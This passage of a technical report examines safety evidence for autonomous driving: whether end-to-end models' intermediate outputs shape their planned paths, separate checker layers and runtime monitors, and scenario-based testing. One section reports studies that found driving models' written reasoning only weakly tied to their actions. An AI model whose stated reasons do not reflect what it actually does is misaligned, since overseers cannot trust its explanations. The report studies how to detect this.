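A modular design lets a developer measure each part, but outsiders benefit only if the developer shares the results. In his article, Agarwal calls modules "certifiable" but names none that anyone has certified. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give Mobileye's target of 10 million hours between failures but no measured figure for its system. Waymo says that its structured outputs allow powerful safety checks while the car drives, but it doesn't say how often those outputs are wrong or how often the checks miss a dangerous plan.

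The end-to-end developers' accounts have similar gaps. In *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023), Waabi promises further evidence in later publications and in its safety case. FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation* reports that Urtasun criticised the industry for keeping safety measurements private and that Waabi offers regulators access to its simulator. That access would let a regulator choose tests the company had not prepared for, which is more useful than a claim that the model is verifiable. Koopman goes further in IEEE Spectrum, proposing that companies explain to an independent agency how well their training and test data represent different situations, and why their simulations are adequate for the places where the cars will drive. Reviewers could sign confidentiality agreements, as they do in aviation, so a company would not have to publish its algorithms.

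## Intermediate outputs of end-to-end models as evidence

Many end-to-end models produce a map of the road, a list of nearby objects or a written reason for the next manoeuvre, in addition to a planned path. Developers point to these intermediate outputs when critics call their models black boxes. How much the outputs add to a safety argument depends on how the model produces them and whether they affect the planned path.

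### How one network learns several tasks

Developers obtain such outputs through auxiliary supervision, which means training a driving model to produce them as well as driving decisions. A shared encoder turns the camera images x into a long list of numbers, z = E(x), called features. Several smaller networks, called heads, then read those features. One head produces the planned path, another the object boxes, another the map. Training minimises a weighted sum of their errors:

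L = L_path + w₁L_objects + w₂L_map.

The path error usually measures the distance from the path a human driver took, and the other errors measure disagreement with labels for the objects and the map. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each extra task counts.

Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, described an early version at General Motors in Israel. Their network predicted a path, the car's angle to the road, and its distances from nearby cars and lane markings. They avoided making the path fully dependent on these extra outputs so that the network could also learn from things nobody had labelled.

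Every term in the sum adjusts the encoder, so the object term trains it to represent where pedestrians are. But that term does not train the path head to use this information. Suppose the features were two numbers, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the curvature of the lane. The object head could output the distance perfectly while the path head gave it a weight of zero. Only the path error penalises this, and only if the training data include enough scenes in which a human driver slowed for a pedestrian.

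### UniAD and PARA-Drive

Two research models connect their heads in different ways. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, which connects them in a chain. Its encoder produces a grid of features for the area around the car, seen from above. Successive modules then track road users, map the road, forecast movements and predict which grid cells will be occupied.

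Most of what passes between UniAD's modules is not readable boxes but queries, lists of numbers that each stand for one object or road element. The car has a query of its own, which interacts with the others in the forecasting module. The planner combines that query with the navigation command, consults the overhead features again and produces a path. An optimiser then shifts the path to minimise

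λ₁ × (distance from the original path) + λ₂ × (closeness to occupied cells).

The occupancy map therefore changes the path directly, unlike the object boxes and the road map. The path can still depend on the queries used to produce the boxes and the road map.

In *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), the heads for mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning run in parallel on the same overhead features rather than in a chain, and the planner uses no output from the others. A developer can switch off the other three heads in the car, which makes the model about 2.8 times as fast as UniAD. The paper reports no separate planning score for this mode because switching the heads off does not change the planned path.

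PARA-Drive's outputs were about as accurate as UniAD's when both models had image encoders of the same size. Its average precision for detection was 0.37, compared with 0.38 for UniAD, and the overlap between predicted and true road area was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for UniAD. An engineer who saw only these scores could not tell which model's planner used the other modules' results.

Newer designs have moved further from the chain of perception, prediction and planning. In *DriveTransformer*, Jia, You and colleagues (2025) attribute accumulated errors and unstable training to the chain's fixed order. All four heads of *BADAS-3.0* (2026), which drives from one camera, use the same 2,048 blocks of image features. Guan and colleagues list World4Drive, which plans from an internal representation of the scene without perception labels.

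*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple turns, describes three other recent designs. WA-JEPA plans from camera features and an imagined future scene, DrivoR proposes 64 paths and lets a learned scorer choose one, and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. WA-JEPA scores 44.9 out of 100 on HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, compared with 35.3 for DrivoR and 32.1 for UniAD. UniAD is no longer a leading model, but researchers still use it to study how readable outputs relate to driving.

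### A pedestrian on the planned path

An intermediate output is evidence about how the car drives only if it passes three tests:

- Accuracy: the output matches what is on the road.
- Dependence: the driving decision changes when the output, or the information behind it, changes.
- Coverage: the output contains what a safe decision requires.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the right of the car's path steps off the kerb and walks towards the path at 1.5 m/s. The model's intermediate output places her within 20 centimetres of her true position in every frame, but its planned trajectory continues straight at the same speed, which would bring the car and the pedestrian to the same point in three seconds.

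The accuracy test compares the drawing with her true position, and the model passes. A detection benchmark would give it full marks.

The dependence test changes the information about a person in the scene at one of three places and checks whether the planned path changes. Moving the person in the object head's output has no effect in a design like PARA-Drive, because the planner doesn't receive that output. Altering the shared features shows whether the planner uses the same information as the object head. Erasing the person from the camera images shows whether the car reacts to them at all.

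If removing a pedestrian from the images does not change the planned path, the planner was not responding to her. If removing her changes the path but altering the features used to produce the intermediate output does not, the planner must be detecting her in some other way. The accuracy of that output would then be weak evidence of how reliably the car reacts to pedestrians.

The coverage test is whether a competent planner could have avoided the pedestrian using the output alone. If the output gives her position but not her walking speed, she appears to be standing 4.5 metres clear of the path, and a planner that relied entirely on this accurate output would still hit her.

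UniAD may have a coverage gap of this kind. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes UniAD's occupancy map as a prediction for vehicles. If the map leaves out pedestrians, the optimiser cannot move the path away from them. UniAD's original collision score left out pedestrians. When Weng and colleagues included pedestrians in their corrected version of the score, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.40%.

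Unless the plan depends on the detections, a good detection score puts no useful limit on how often the plan is bad. Suppose the planned path runs through one pedestrian in 1,000, while the object head misses only one in 10,000. Even if every miss led to a bad path, misses would account for only a tenth of the bad paths. In the other nine tenths, the model would have detected the pedestrian and planned a path through them anyway. If the object head is the listed part, those cases fall into the residual term, and a better object head would not prevent them.

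### Leaving tasks out of training

Switching off a head in a finished model is different from never training that head. Weng and colleagues trained versions of their planner without one of the extra tasks. Each version took as input only the overhead features, the command and the car's own state.

| Task left out of training | Collision rate | Paths leaving the road | Average distance from the human path |
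|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.57 m |
| Mapping | 0.16% | 0.71% | 0.53 m |
| Occupancy | 0.64% | 4.19% | 0.82 m |
| Motion forecasting | 0.60% | 4.05% | 0.86 m |

Training on the occupancy and forecasting tasks evidently helped the encoder learn features that improved planning. The mapping task helped keep paths on the road, although the collision rate was slightly lower without it. These results support using auxiliary supervision, but they do not show that the path in any particular scene agrees with the model's predicted map.

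Other training methods may provide the same benefit. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a model without the usual perception modules or hand-made 3D labels, and reports a collision rate of 0.43% three seconds ahead, against 0.71% for UniAD. However, Weng and colleagues found that UniAD's scoring method registered collisions in about 0.38% of cases even for the recorded human drives, because it did not account for the direction the car was facing and used a coarse grid. All these planning scores come from open-loop tests on recorded data.

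### Changing what the planner receives

Relying on intermediate outputs can make planning worse. When Weng and colleagues removed the optimiser that uses UniAD's occupancy map, the collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. UniAD was trained without the optimiser, which often produced zigzag paths near several objects. *SparseDrive* (2024) also reports that this kind of optimisation made plans more dangerous. Its planner instead used predicted collisions to choose among several candidate paths, which cut the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08%.

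Gao and colleagues found another fault in the optimiser, which does not use UniAD's prediction of where the road is. When the optimiser moved a point on the path by more than a metre, it took the path off the predicted road in 4.6% of cases and brought it back in 0.6%.

A developer could force the path to depend on readable outputs by giving the planner nothing else, but the planner would lose some information. Weng and colleagues replaced the overhead features with boxes from the forecasting module. The collision rate was 0.97%, compared with 0.14% when the planner received the queries behind the boxes and 5.88% when it received only a navigation command. The boxes therefore carried most, but not all, of the useful information.

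The missing information may include how uncertain the model is. *UncAD* (2025) reports that using the predicted map's uncertainty to guide planning reduced collisions by 17% compared with an earlier model, VAD.

A connection between two parts of a network does not guarantee that one uses what the other provides. The only way to establish dependence is to change the value provided and measure what happens. WA-JEPA's planner receives a command to turn left or right, but when Gao and colleagues swapped the two commands at T-junctions, the planned direction changed by less than one degree. The same swap turned UniAD's path by about 80 degrees.

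### Replacing the planner

The closest real counterpart to the pedestrian example is Look's experiment with parked and moving cars. He kept UniAD's perception and forecasting unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones. These planners used UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road masks, with no detailed map or other outside information about the scene.

Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner in the HUGSIM simulator. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. In one scene, a car stood still 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner kept going and hit it after four seconds, while the best hand-written one drove around it.

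UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of those, the best hand-written planner completed the route, so UniAD's outputs contained enough information to drive the route safely. Look attributes these crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and he could not tell whether perception or planning was at fault. He did not repeat the test with perfect object positions, which would have helped him tell the two apart.

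The two planners also move the car differently, so they soon receive different images. Some of the 31 successes could be due to better timing. Caution alone does not explain the overall gain, because the gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in the scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

The hand-written planners also revealed gaps in UniAD's outputs. The best planner brought no improvement against cars that steered towards the automated car, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. This planner also left the route more often at junctions, where the predicted road often omitted the branch it needed. Giving a planner only the readable outputs is therefore a practical way to test their coverage. Look's simulator inserted only cars, so his results do not show whether UniAD's outputs cover pedestrians well enough.

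### Whether written reasons determine the path

Vision-language driving models can produce written reasoning, which seems easier to understand than a grid of occupied cells. For example, a model might write that it is stopping for a pedestrian and then plan a path. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually reaches its decision. Learning to write explanations can improve a model's driving even if the explanations are not faithful.

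Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their written reasoning. They might replace a decision to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing with a statement that the way ahead is clear. The images and the record of the car's motion stayed the same. Because any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

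effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase.

Editing the text had a small effect on the path compared with blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because blanking removes everything the model can see. It would be more direct to compare the effect with how far the path should move if the model followed the edited text. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² instead of holding its speed covers 13.5 metres less over the next three seconds.

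Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models had named as reasons for their actions, then let the models write new reasoning and plan again. They conclude from both experiments that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a similar standard, that removing a critical object from the written reasoning should change the path in a predictable way.

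*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that two driving models planned nearly the same path without their reasoning, as long as they had the images and the car's past motion. It calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". In general-purpose vision-language models, changing the reasoning barely affected the path, but deleting it could make the path collapse. These models seemed to need some text but not to follow its content.

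A model's text and actions can also agree without one causing the other. According to Gao and colleagues, when Alpamayo 1.5 named the correct turn, its path turned that way in 63% to 91% of cases. When it named the wrong turn, its path mostly followed the navigation instruction instead. The model kept its speed after writing that it would stop, yield or follow another car, just as it did after writing that it would go.

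Training can strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its driving decisions. Gammelli and Pavone report that their method improved faithfulness by 4% over one existing training method and by 18% over another, with competitive driving performance. Written reasoning could therefore become better evidence, but a developer would have to test each model for faithfulness.

### Waymo's and Tesla's outputs

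Waymo gives three uses for its foundation model's structured outputs, such as objects and road elements: checking the car's decisions while it drives, running large-scale simulations, and supplying signals for evaluation and training.

None of these three uses requires the path to depend on the structured outputs. A checker can compare a path with a list of objects even if the planner never used the list. A simulator can generate camera and lidar data from a compact description of a scene, and an automated critic can use the same description to judge whether a path came too close to someone. But all three uses need the outputs to be accurate and cover what matters.

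The same encoder produces the objects and the embeddings, so a pedestrian it misses could be absent from both the object list and the information used to plan the path. Waymo also trains smaller models to imitate its large ones and runs the smaller models in its cars, so the smaller models' error rate is the one that matters for safety.

Tesla has described similar outputs. Elluswamy's remark that everything except the control actions is auxiliary suggests that these outputs come from parallel heads, but it doesn't explain how the heads connect to the planner. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) says that UniAD's design drew on Tesla's occupancy network, but experiments on UniAD cannot show how Tesla's current system works.

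Waymo has explained the purpose of its intermediate outputs more clearly than Tesla has. The public evidence for both companies consists of descriptions and demonstrations, not measurements of accuracy or dependence.

### What an outsider can check

A passenger can roughly check the accuracy of a car's display by comparing it with the street, but this doesn't show whether the car's driving depends on the displayed outputs. PARA-Drive's extra heads, for example, can run at a reduced rate just to supply a display, and the car would drive the same way without them.

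On a test track, an outsider can run a car with and without a dummy pedestrian in the road and compare how the car behaves. This shows whether the car responds to a pedestrian, but not whether the response depends on the pedestrian figure in the car's display. Finding that out requires access to the model, or a developer willing to run the test and share the results.

Researchers can do this with published models. Gao and colleagues tested six, but left out three recent methods whose authors had not released working code and weights. A regulator with access to a commercial system could ask for the error rates of the software in the car, by distance and type of road user. It could also choose scenes and require the developer to alter or delete an output in them and record the path before and after.

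A developer can also get useful evidence from driving logs without human labels by counting how often the model's planned path crosses an object the model has detected. The count would omit every object the model missed, but it would show how often the planned path is inconsistent with the model's own detections.

### Uses that do not require dependence

If an output fails the dependence test, a developer cannot use its accuracy as evidence that the car drives safely, or present the output as the reason for a manoeuvre. The output can still be useful for training the encoder, building simulations and finding faults.

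Intermediate outputs are more useful for locating a fault when they include the relevant object than when they omit it. If the object head detected a pedestrian but the model planned a path through her, the encoder had recorded her position, and engineers should examine the forecast or the planner. If the object head did not detect her, the planner may still have had the information, because that head may have failed to extract it from the shared features.

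Cross-checking a path against the model's intermediate outputs also works when the path does not depend on them, if they are accurate and complete enough. In the earlier example, the path ran through one pedestrian in 1,000 and the object head missed one in 10,000. A check that rejected every path through a detected pedestrian would stop at least nine tenths of the bad paths.

The planner's dependence on the object head can even make this check less useful. Suppose the planner relied on the head so completely that it endangered only the pedestrians the head had missed. The path would then always be consistent with the object list, and every dangerous path would pass the check.

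## Checking each planned path with a separate safety layer

A safety layer is a separate component that checks each path the driving network plans and can reject or replace it. It may allow a developer to stop the car from following a dangerous path, even if the developer cannot show how rarely the network plans one. The layer has a narrower job than the network, so engineers may be able to specify and test it even when they cannot do so for the network.

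### From Simplex to the doer and checker

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the machine approaches a safety limit. The simpler controller can perform the task badly as long as it keeps the machine safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers extended this architecture to driving.

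The US patent *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes a related pattern called doer/checker. The doer controls the car, and the checker confirms that each command is safe before the car executes it. The doer may fail in any way, "even maliciously". Engineers develop the checker to a higher standard, possibly without machine learning. A second copy of the doer would not help, because the same software defect would make both copies fail at the same time.

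In earlier doer/checker designs, a checker that finds a fault shuts down both itself and the doer. That works for a machine that is safe when it stops, but Steiner writes in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that self-driving cars must keep operating after a failure. Koopman and colleagues therefore add a second doer/checker pair whose only task is to bring the car to safety. The car follows the normal path if it passes its check, the emergency path if only that one passes, and a default command if neither does.

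### How much a checker can reduce the risk

The car executes an unsafe path only if the planner proposes one and the checker misses it:

P(unsafe path executed) = P(unsafe proposal) × P(checker misses it, given an unsafe proposal).

Suppose the planner proposes one unsafe path per 100,000 miles. If the checker misses 1% of them, the car executes one unsafe path per 10 million miles. If the planner and checker share a perception system, and its errors make the checker miss half of the unsafe paths, the car executes one per 200,000 miles. Even if shared errors hide only 5% of the unsafe paths and the checker misses 1% of the rest, the car executes about one per 1.7 million miles, roughly six times the rate in the first case.

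The formula also appears to greatly reduce the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 miles without an unsafe proposal would support the planner's rate, and 300 rejections out of 300 unsafe paths would support the checker's. Together, these results would give at least 90% confidence that the checker passes at most one unsafe path per 10 million miles. Testing the whole car would require about 23 million miles without an unsafe path for the same confidence.

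It is difficult to get 300 unsafe paths that represent the planner's real mistakes. A tester can take recordings of ordinary driving and draw paths through the pedestrians in them. This tests the checker's rules, but mostly in scenes where the pedestrians are easy to detect. The planner's real mistakes may occur in scenes that are hard for the checker too. Collecting 300 of those mistakes would take 30 million miles of driving, which limits the saving for the same reason as with redundant sensors.

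*SafetyNet* (2021) reports that adding a fallback layer to a learned planner reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40% in simulation. The layer intervened most often because the planned path left the drivable surface or touched the predicted position of another road user. If the same layer prevented 95% of the unsafe paths in the example, the car would execute one unsafe path per 2 million miles.

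### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

A car can follow the majority when three sensors disagree about whether to brake, but there may be no majority when three systems each draw the lane in a slightly different place. For such cases, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a Mobileye slide deck by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes giving the systems different jobs. The primary predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's otherwise.

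Suppose each system is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The final answer is then wrong in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

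The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, which equals the error of a two-out-of-three majority vote. Every case requires at least two systems to be wrong, so the error is of order ε².

The slides use an example failure rate of one in 1,000 hours. With each hour treated as one trial, the combination would fail about once in 330,000 hours. To reach Mobileye's target of 10 million hours, each system would have to fail at most about once in 5,500 hours. But if each system failed once in 1,000 hours and a tenth of those failures came from a cause that disabled all three, the combination would fail about once in 10,000 hours.

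Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue for training the systems separately. In their synthetic example, radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard. Three separately trained networks with a majority vote easily reach an error of order ε². A single network trained on all three inputs stays at ε for 1/ε times as long as it takes to learn the camera task alone. This result applies to one constructed problem and does not cover commercial driving networks. Mobileye also uses an end-to-end output that directly produces control commands, but the slides describe it as a redundant component with a low mean time between failures.

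### A rule for rejecting paths

A checker needs a definition of an unsafe path. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in 2017, provides one in the form of minimum distances. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the car's speed and ρ its response time. It may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f.

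With the numbers from the first braking example, where both cars travel at 15 m/s, the minimum gap is 22.5 metres if the following car holds its speed during the response. If it may accelerate at 2 m/s², the minimum is about 30 metres. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the following car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum and keeps braking until it has restored the gap or stopped.

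This calculation is short enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, but its inputs come from perception. If the car in front is travelling at 10 m/s and perception measures 15 m/s, the checker accepts a gap of 30 metres when the rule requires 38.

An explicit rule is also useful to regulators. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that in addition to achieving a good failure rate, developers should eliminate unreasonable risks and disclose how they distinguish these from reasonable ones. Developers can document part of that distinction with a distance formula and its assumed braking rates.

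### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as separate from the generative model that produces the car's trajectories. In its August 2026 post, Waymo says the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company calls this design "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale.

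The same post describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it differs from the simple verified controller in Simplex. A limit on braking can be exact even if a learned model predicts whether a path will exceed it, but that model then needs its own statistical evidence. Using a learned model may be justified because judging whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do.

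Waymo also calls the layer independent, but separate software can still fail for the same reasons as the planner. Waymo does not explain in the post whether the layer has its own perception or relies on the foundation model's structured outputs, and it does not give the share of unsafe paths that the layer misses.

### NVIDIA's parallel stack

NVIDIA's design is closer to the original doer/checker pattern. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end driving system paired with a "parallel classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows a modular stack of perception, prediction and planning beside the end-to-end model. Safety guardrails then pass either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan to the car's controls.

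In June 2026, NVIDIA described these guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions. The layer that contains them also has automatic emergency braking and its own perception. The separate perception removes one obvious shared cause of failure, although both stacks may still depend on the same sensors.

The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, and Kani says NVIDIA's software contributed to the result. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and driver assistance, so the result doesn't show how often the guardrails would miss an unsafe end-to-end plan. NVIDIA offers the software for production as advanced Level 2 driver assistance and presents Level 4 as a later step. Until then, a human driver is a further check on both stacks.

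### Whether the checker sees the road correctly

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several checking architectures in simulation. With the same fault in the world models of two channels, collisions increased in the architectures that relied on those two channels. These architectures still avoided a collision in two of the seven tests. In one of those two tests, the fallback planner's braking left enough room for a merging vehicle.

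Giving the checker its own perception reduces this problem but does not remove it, since even camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. Developers can also make the checker's task easier. University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety* observes that object detectors usually combine detecting that something is there with identifying what it is. A checker often needs only the detection. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, but a checker that checked only for something moving into the car's path would not have needed a label.

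Chow, Richmond and colleagues take another approach in *Certified Control*, proposing a small monitor that engineers can trust together with the sensor hardware, low-level control and actuators. Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that the main controller sends the monitor an argument that its proposed action is safe. The monitor checks this argument instead of interpreting the sensor data itself. The controller might, for example, submit lidar points showing clear road ahead. A controller that failed to notice a pedestrian would still need evidence that the space she occupies is empty before the monitor accepted a path through it. The monitor would probably also reject safe paths when the evidence is weak.

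### Whether the car has a safe alternative

The checker can correctly reject a path but do so too late to prevent a collision. The car in the dry-road example needs 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the checker rejects its path 25 metres from an obstacle, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h), even if the brakes respond instantly.

The checker therefore has to reject a path while the car can still do something else. One way is to accept a new path only if the car could follow it until the next check and still have a safe way to stop. The car stores that stopping path and uses it if the next proposed path fails the check. Koopman and colleagues' design stores an emergency path and checks that it still fits the car's current state before using it. If the car starts with a safe stopping path, every check is correct, and the world changes only in ways the checker allowed for, the car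 will always have a safe way to stop. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may make both the new path and the stored one unsafe.

Stopping or pulling over can itself be dangerous. A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out the manoeuvre its designers had chosen for use after a collision. The fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis, especially in a driverless car. NVIDIA notes that a Level 2 system can return control to the driver after a failure, while a Level 3 or 4 system has to keep operating until it reaches a minimal-risk condition.

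### How often the checker rejects safe paths

At 25 miles per hour and ten plans per second, the planner in the example produces one unsafe plan in every 144 million. A checker that wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million would therefore raise 144 false alarms for every unsafe plan, or about one every 28 hours of driving.

If every false alarm causes hard braking and one in 1,000 of these events leads to a rear-end crash, the checker causes a crash about every 690,000 miles. That harm would outweigh the benefit of reducing unsafe paths to one per 10 million miles. False alarms do much less harm if the fallback path is nearly as good as the original, as it might be when two systems draw slightly different lanes.

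*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives an illustrative target of one false emergency braking event per 10,000 hours at high speed. In the example above, this would mean wrongly rejecting no more than one plan in 360 million, and would reduce the resulting crashes to one per 250 million miles. The paper treats open-loop replay as sufficient for testing such a target, because the false trigger is itself the failure, so the tester does not need to know what happens next. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 hours of representative recordings without a false trigger would be enough.

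This makes false rejections much easier to measure than missed unsafe paths. But developers have to control both, and loosening the checker's limits to reduce false rejections lets more unsafe paths through. Uber made an extreme version of that choice when it delayed braking by one second.

A separate safety layer can also make ordinary driving worse. SafetyNet's fallback layer increased overly passive behaviour by 29.5%. In *The Safety Shell*'s tests, a checker based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could not keep the car going when an object remained in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². An architecture with a third channel kept the car available more often and needed such hard braking in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s.

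### What tests of the checker can support

Engineers can write down requirements for a safety layer, even when the rest of the driving system is end-to-end. They can prove that the layer calculates stopping distances correctly, measure how often its perception misses an obstacle, and time its response. A modular stack offers the same kinds of component-level evidence. This evidence is relevant to the whole car because every planned path has to pass the layer's check.

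Retraining the driving network does not invalidate the tests of the checker's rules, but it can change the checker's miss rate because the new planner may make different mistakes. Training the planner to satisfy the checker could raise that rate. The planner would stop proposing the unsafe paths that the checker catches, so most of the remaining unsafe paths would be ones the checker misses. The car would still be safer, but the checker would be responsible for less of the improvement.

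The rules also don't cover every hazard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most existing checks concern collisions, the edge of the road and whether a local manoeuvre is feasible. Driving past the school at the speed limit, as in the earlier example, can pass all of these checks and still be unsafe. Such a path belongs to the residual term, because the planner's proposal is unsafe even though the checker meets every requirement.

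These omissions and the shared errors limit how much a developer can claim from tests of the checker. If one in 20 unsafe paths passes because a rule is missing or because the planner and checker both misperceive the scene, the checker can reduce the rate of unsafe paths by a factor of 20 at most, even if it catches the other 19.

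## Scenario tests between component checks and road mileage

In a scenario test, engineers run the complete driving software through a chosen situation. They can use it to look for rules missing from a safety layer and for errors the layer shares with the planner. The test covers more than a component check because the parts run together, and engineers don't have to wait for the situation to occur on the road. The result's value depends on which situations the developer has listed, how often each one occurs, and how accurately the test reproduces it.

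### From a description to one test

The German research project PEGASUS introduced three levels of scenario description, which several standards have since adopted. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a slower car moving from the next motorway lane into the gap ahead of the automated car. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges:

- speed of the automated car: 25 to 35 m/s
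- speed of the other car: 15 to 30 m/s
- gap when the other car enters the lane: 5 to 80 metres
- duration of the lane change: 2 to 6 seconds

A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value, so a tester can run it. For example, the automated car travels at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, the gap is 25 metres, and the lane change takes three seconds.

If the automated car's brakes take hold one second after the other car enters its lane, the gap will already have shrunk from 25 metres to 15. To avoid a collision, the automated car must lose its 10 m/s of extra speed before the gap closes, which requires braking at 10²/(2 × 15) = 3.3 m/s² or more. With an initial gap of 60 metres, 1 m/s² would be enough. With an initial gap of 15 metres, the car would need 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver even on a dry road. The same logical scenario therefore contains easy, demanding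 and hopeless tests, and a claim that a car "passed the cut-in scenario" means little without the parameter values.

Testing ten values for each of the four parameters takes 10,000 concrete tests. Adding six more parameters (the road's curvature and wetness, the light, the type of vehicle, and the position and speed of a third car) would raise the total to 10 billion. Developers call this the parameter explosion, and because of it they must choose which tests can represent the rest.

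### Coverage in PEGASUS, VVM and ISO 34502

PEGASUS dealt with motorways, where traffic moves in one direction and there are fairly few manoeuvres. It described each scene in layers, such as the road layout, the moving objects and the weather. Developers using its method run most tests in simulation and confirm the results with a few tests on proving grounds and public roads. Coverage here means testing across the parameter ranges of the logical scenarios.

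VV Methods (VVM, 2024), a successor project coordinated by Bosch and BMW, extended the method to city traffic. It systematically breaks down the area where the car will operate, taking account of known hazards, traffic law and the car's expected behaviour. This produces "core" scenarios, the smallest set of non-overlapping logical scenarios that represent the car's uses and hazards and together give a "sufficiently complete" picture of the operational design domain.

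The project supports that claim with a method for describing the domain, a formal proof that the method can generate a sufficiently complete model, and a check during validation that no unknown scenarios appear. The proof cannot show that the tests within each category are adequate. For example, a category for stationary obstacles nominally includes an overturned lorry, but the developer may have tested only parked cars. The argument therefore needs the check against new driving data.

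ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, asks developers to identify risk factors and related critical scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) equates this task with covering as many of the known hazardous scenarios as possible. This aim is more modest than VVM's because it leaves out hazards nobody knows about. Since the scenario parameters combine into too many possible tests to run, the standard suggests dividing the tests into segments and choosing representatives.

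ISO 34502 offers two kinds of pass mark. A developer can set an upper limit on how often the car behaves hazardously, or require it to prevent every accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. The first needs an estimate of how often each scenario occurs, while a developer can apply the second to each scenario separately.

### Adding up the risk

If the scenarios on a list do not overlap, a developer can estimate the car's crash rate by adding up their contributions. Let fᵢ be the number of times per mile that scenario i occurs, and pᵢ the probability that the car crashes when it does. Let f_u and p_u be the same quantities for situations missing from the list. Then

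crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_kp_k + f_up_u.

Suppose a car meets a cut-in every 100 miles and crashes in one in a million of them. Cut-ins then cause 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile. If the car meets an unlisted situation once per million miles and crashes in one in ten of those, they cause 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile. The unlisted situations cause ten times as many crashes as the cut-ins, although the car meets them 10,000 times less often. Preventing every cut-in crash would reduce the combined rate by only 9%.

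The unlisted term, which depends on a list of situations, overlaps with the residual term, which depends on a list of parts. A scenario test can expose many of the failures in the residual term. For example, a braking test on a wet road would have revealed the failure in the wet-road crash described earlier. But scenario tests do not measure failures in situations that nobody has listed.

Simulation makes the listed terms quick to measure. By the 3/n rule, 3 million simulated cut-ins without a crash would support the figure of one in a million, provided that their speeds and gaps follow the same distribution as on real roads. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter that many cut-ins. If each lasts ten seconds, 1,000 computers running in real time could simulate them all in about eight hours. But if real drivers leave very small gaps twice as often as the simulated ones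 do, the true crash probability could be about twice the estimate.

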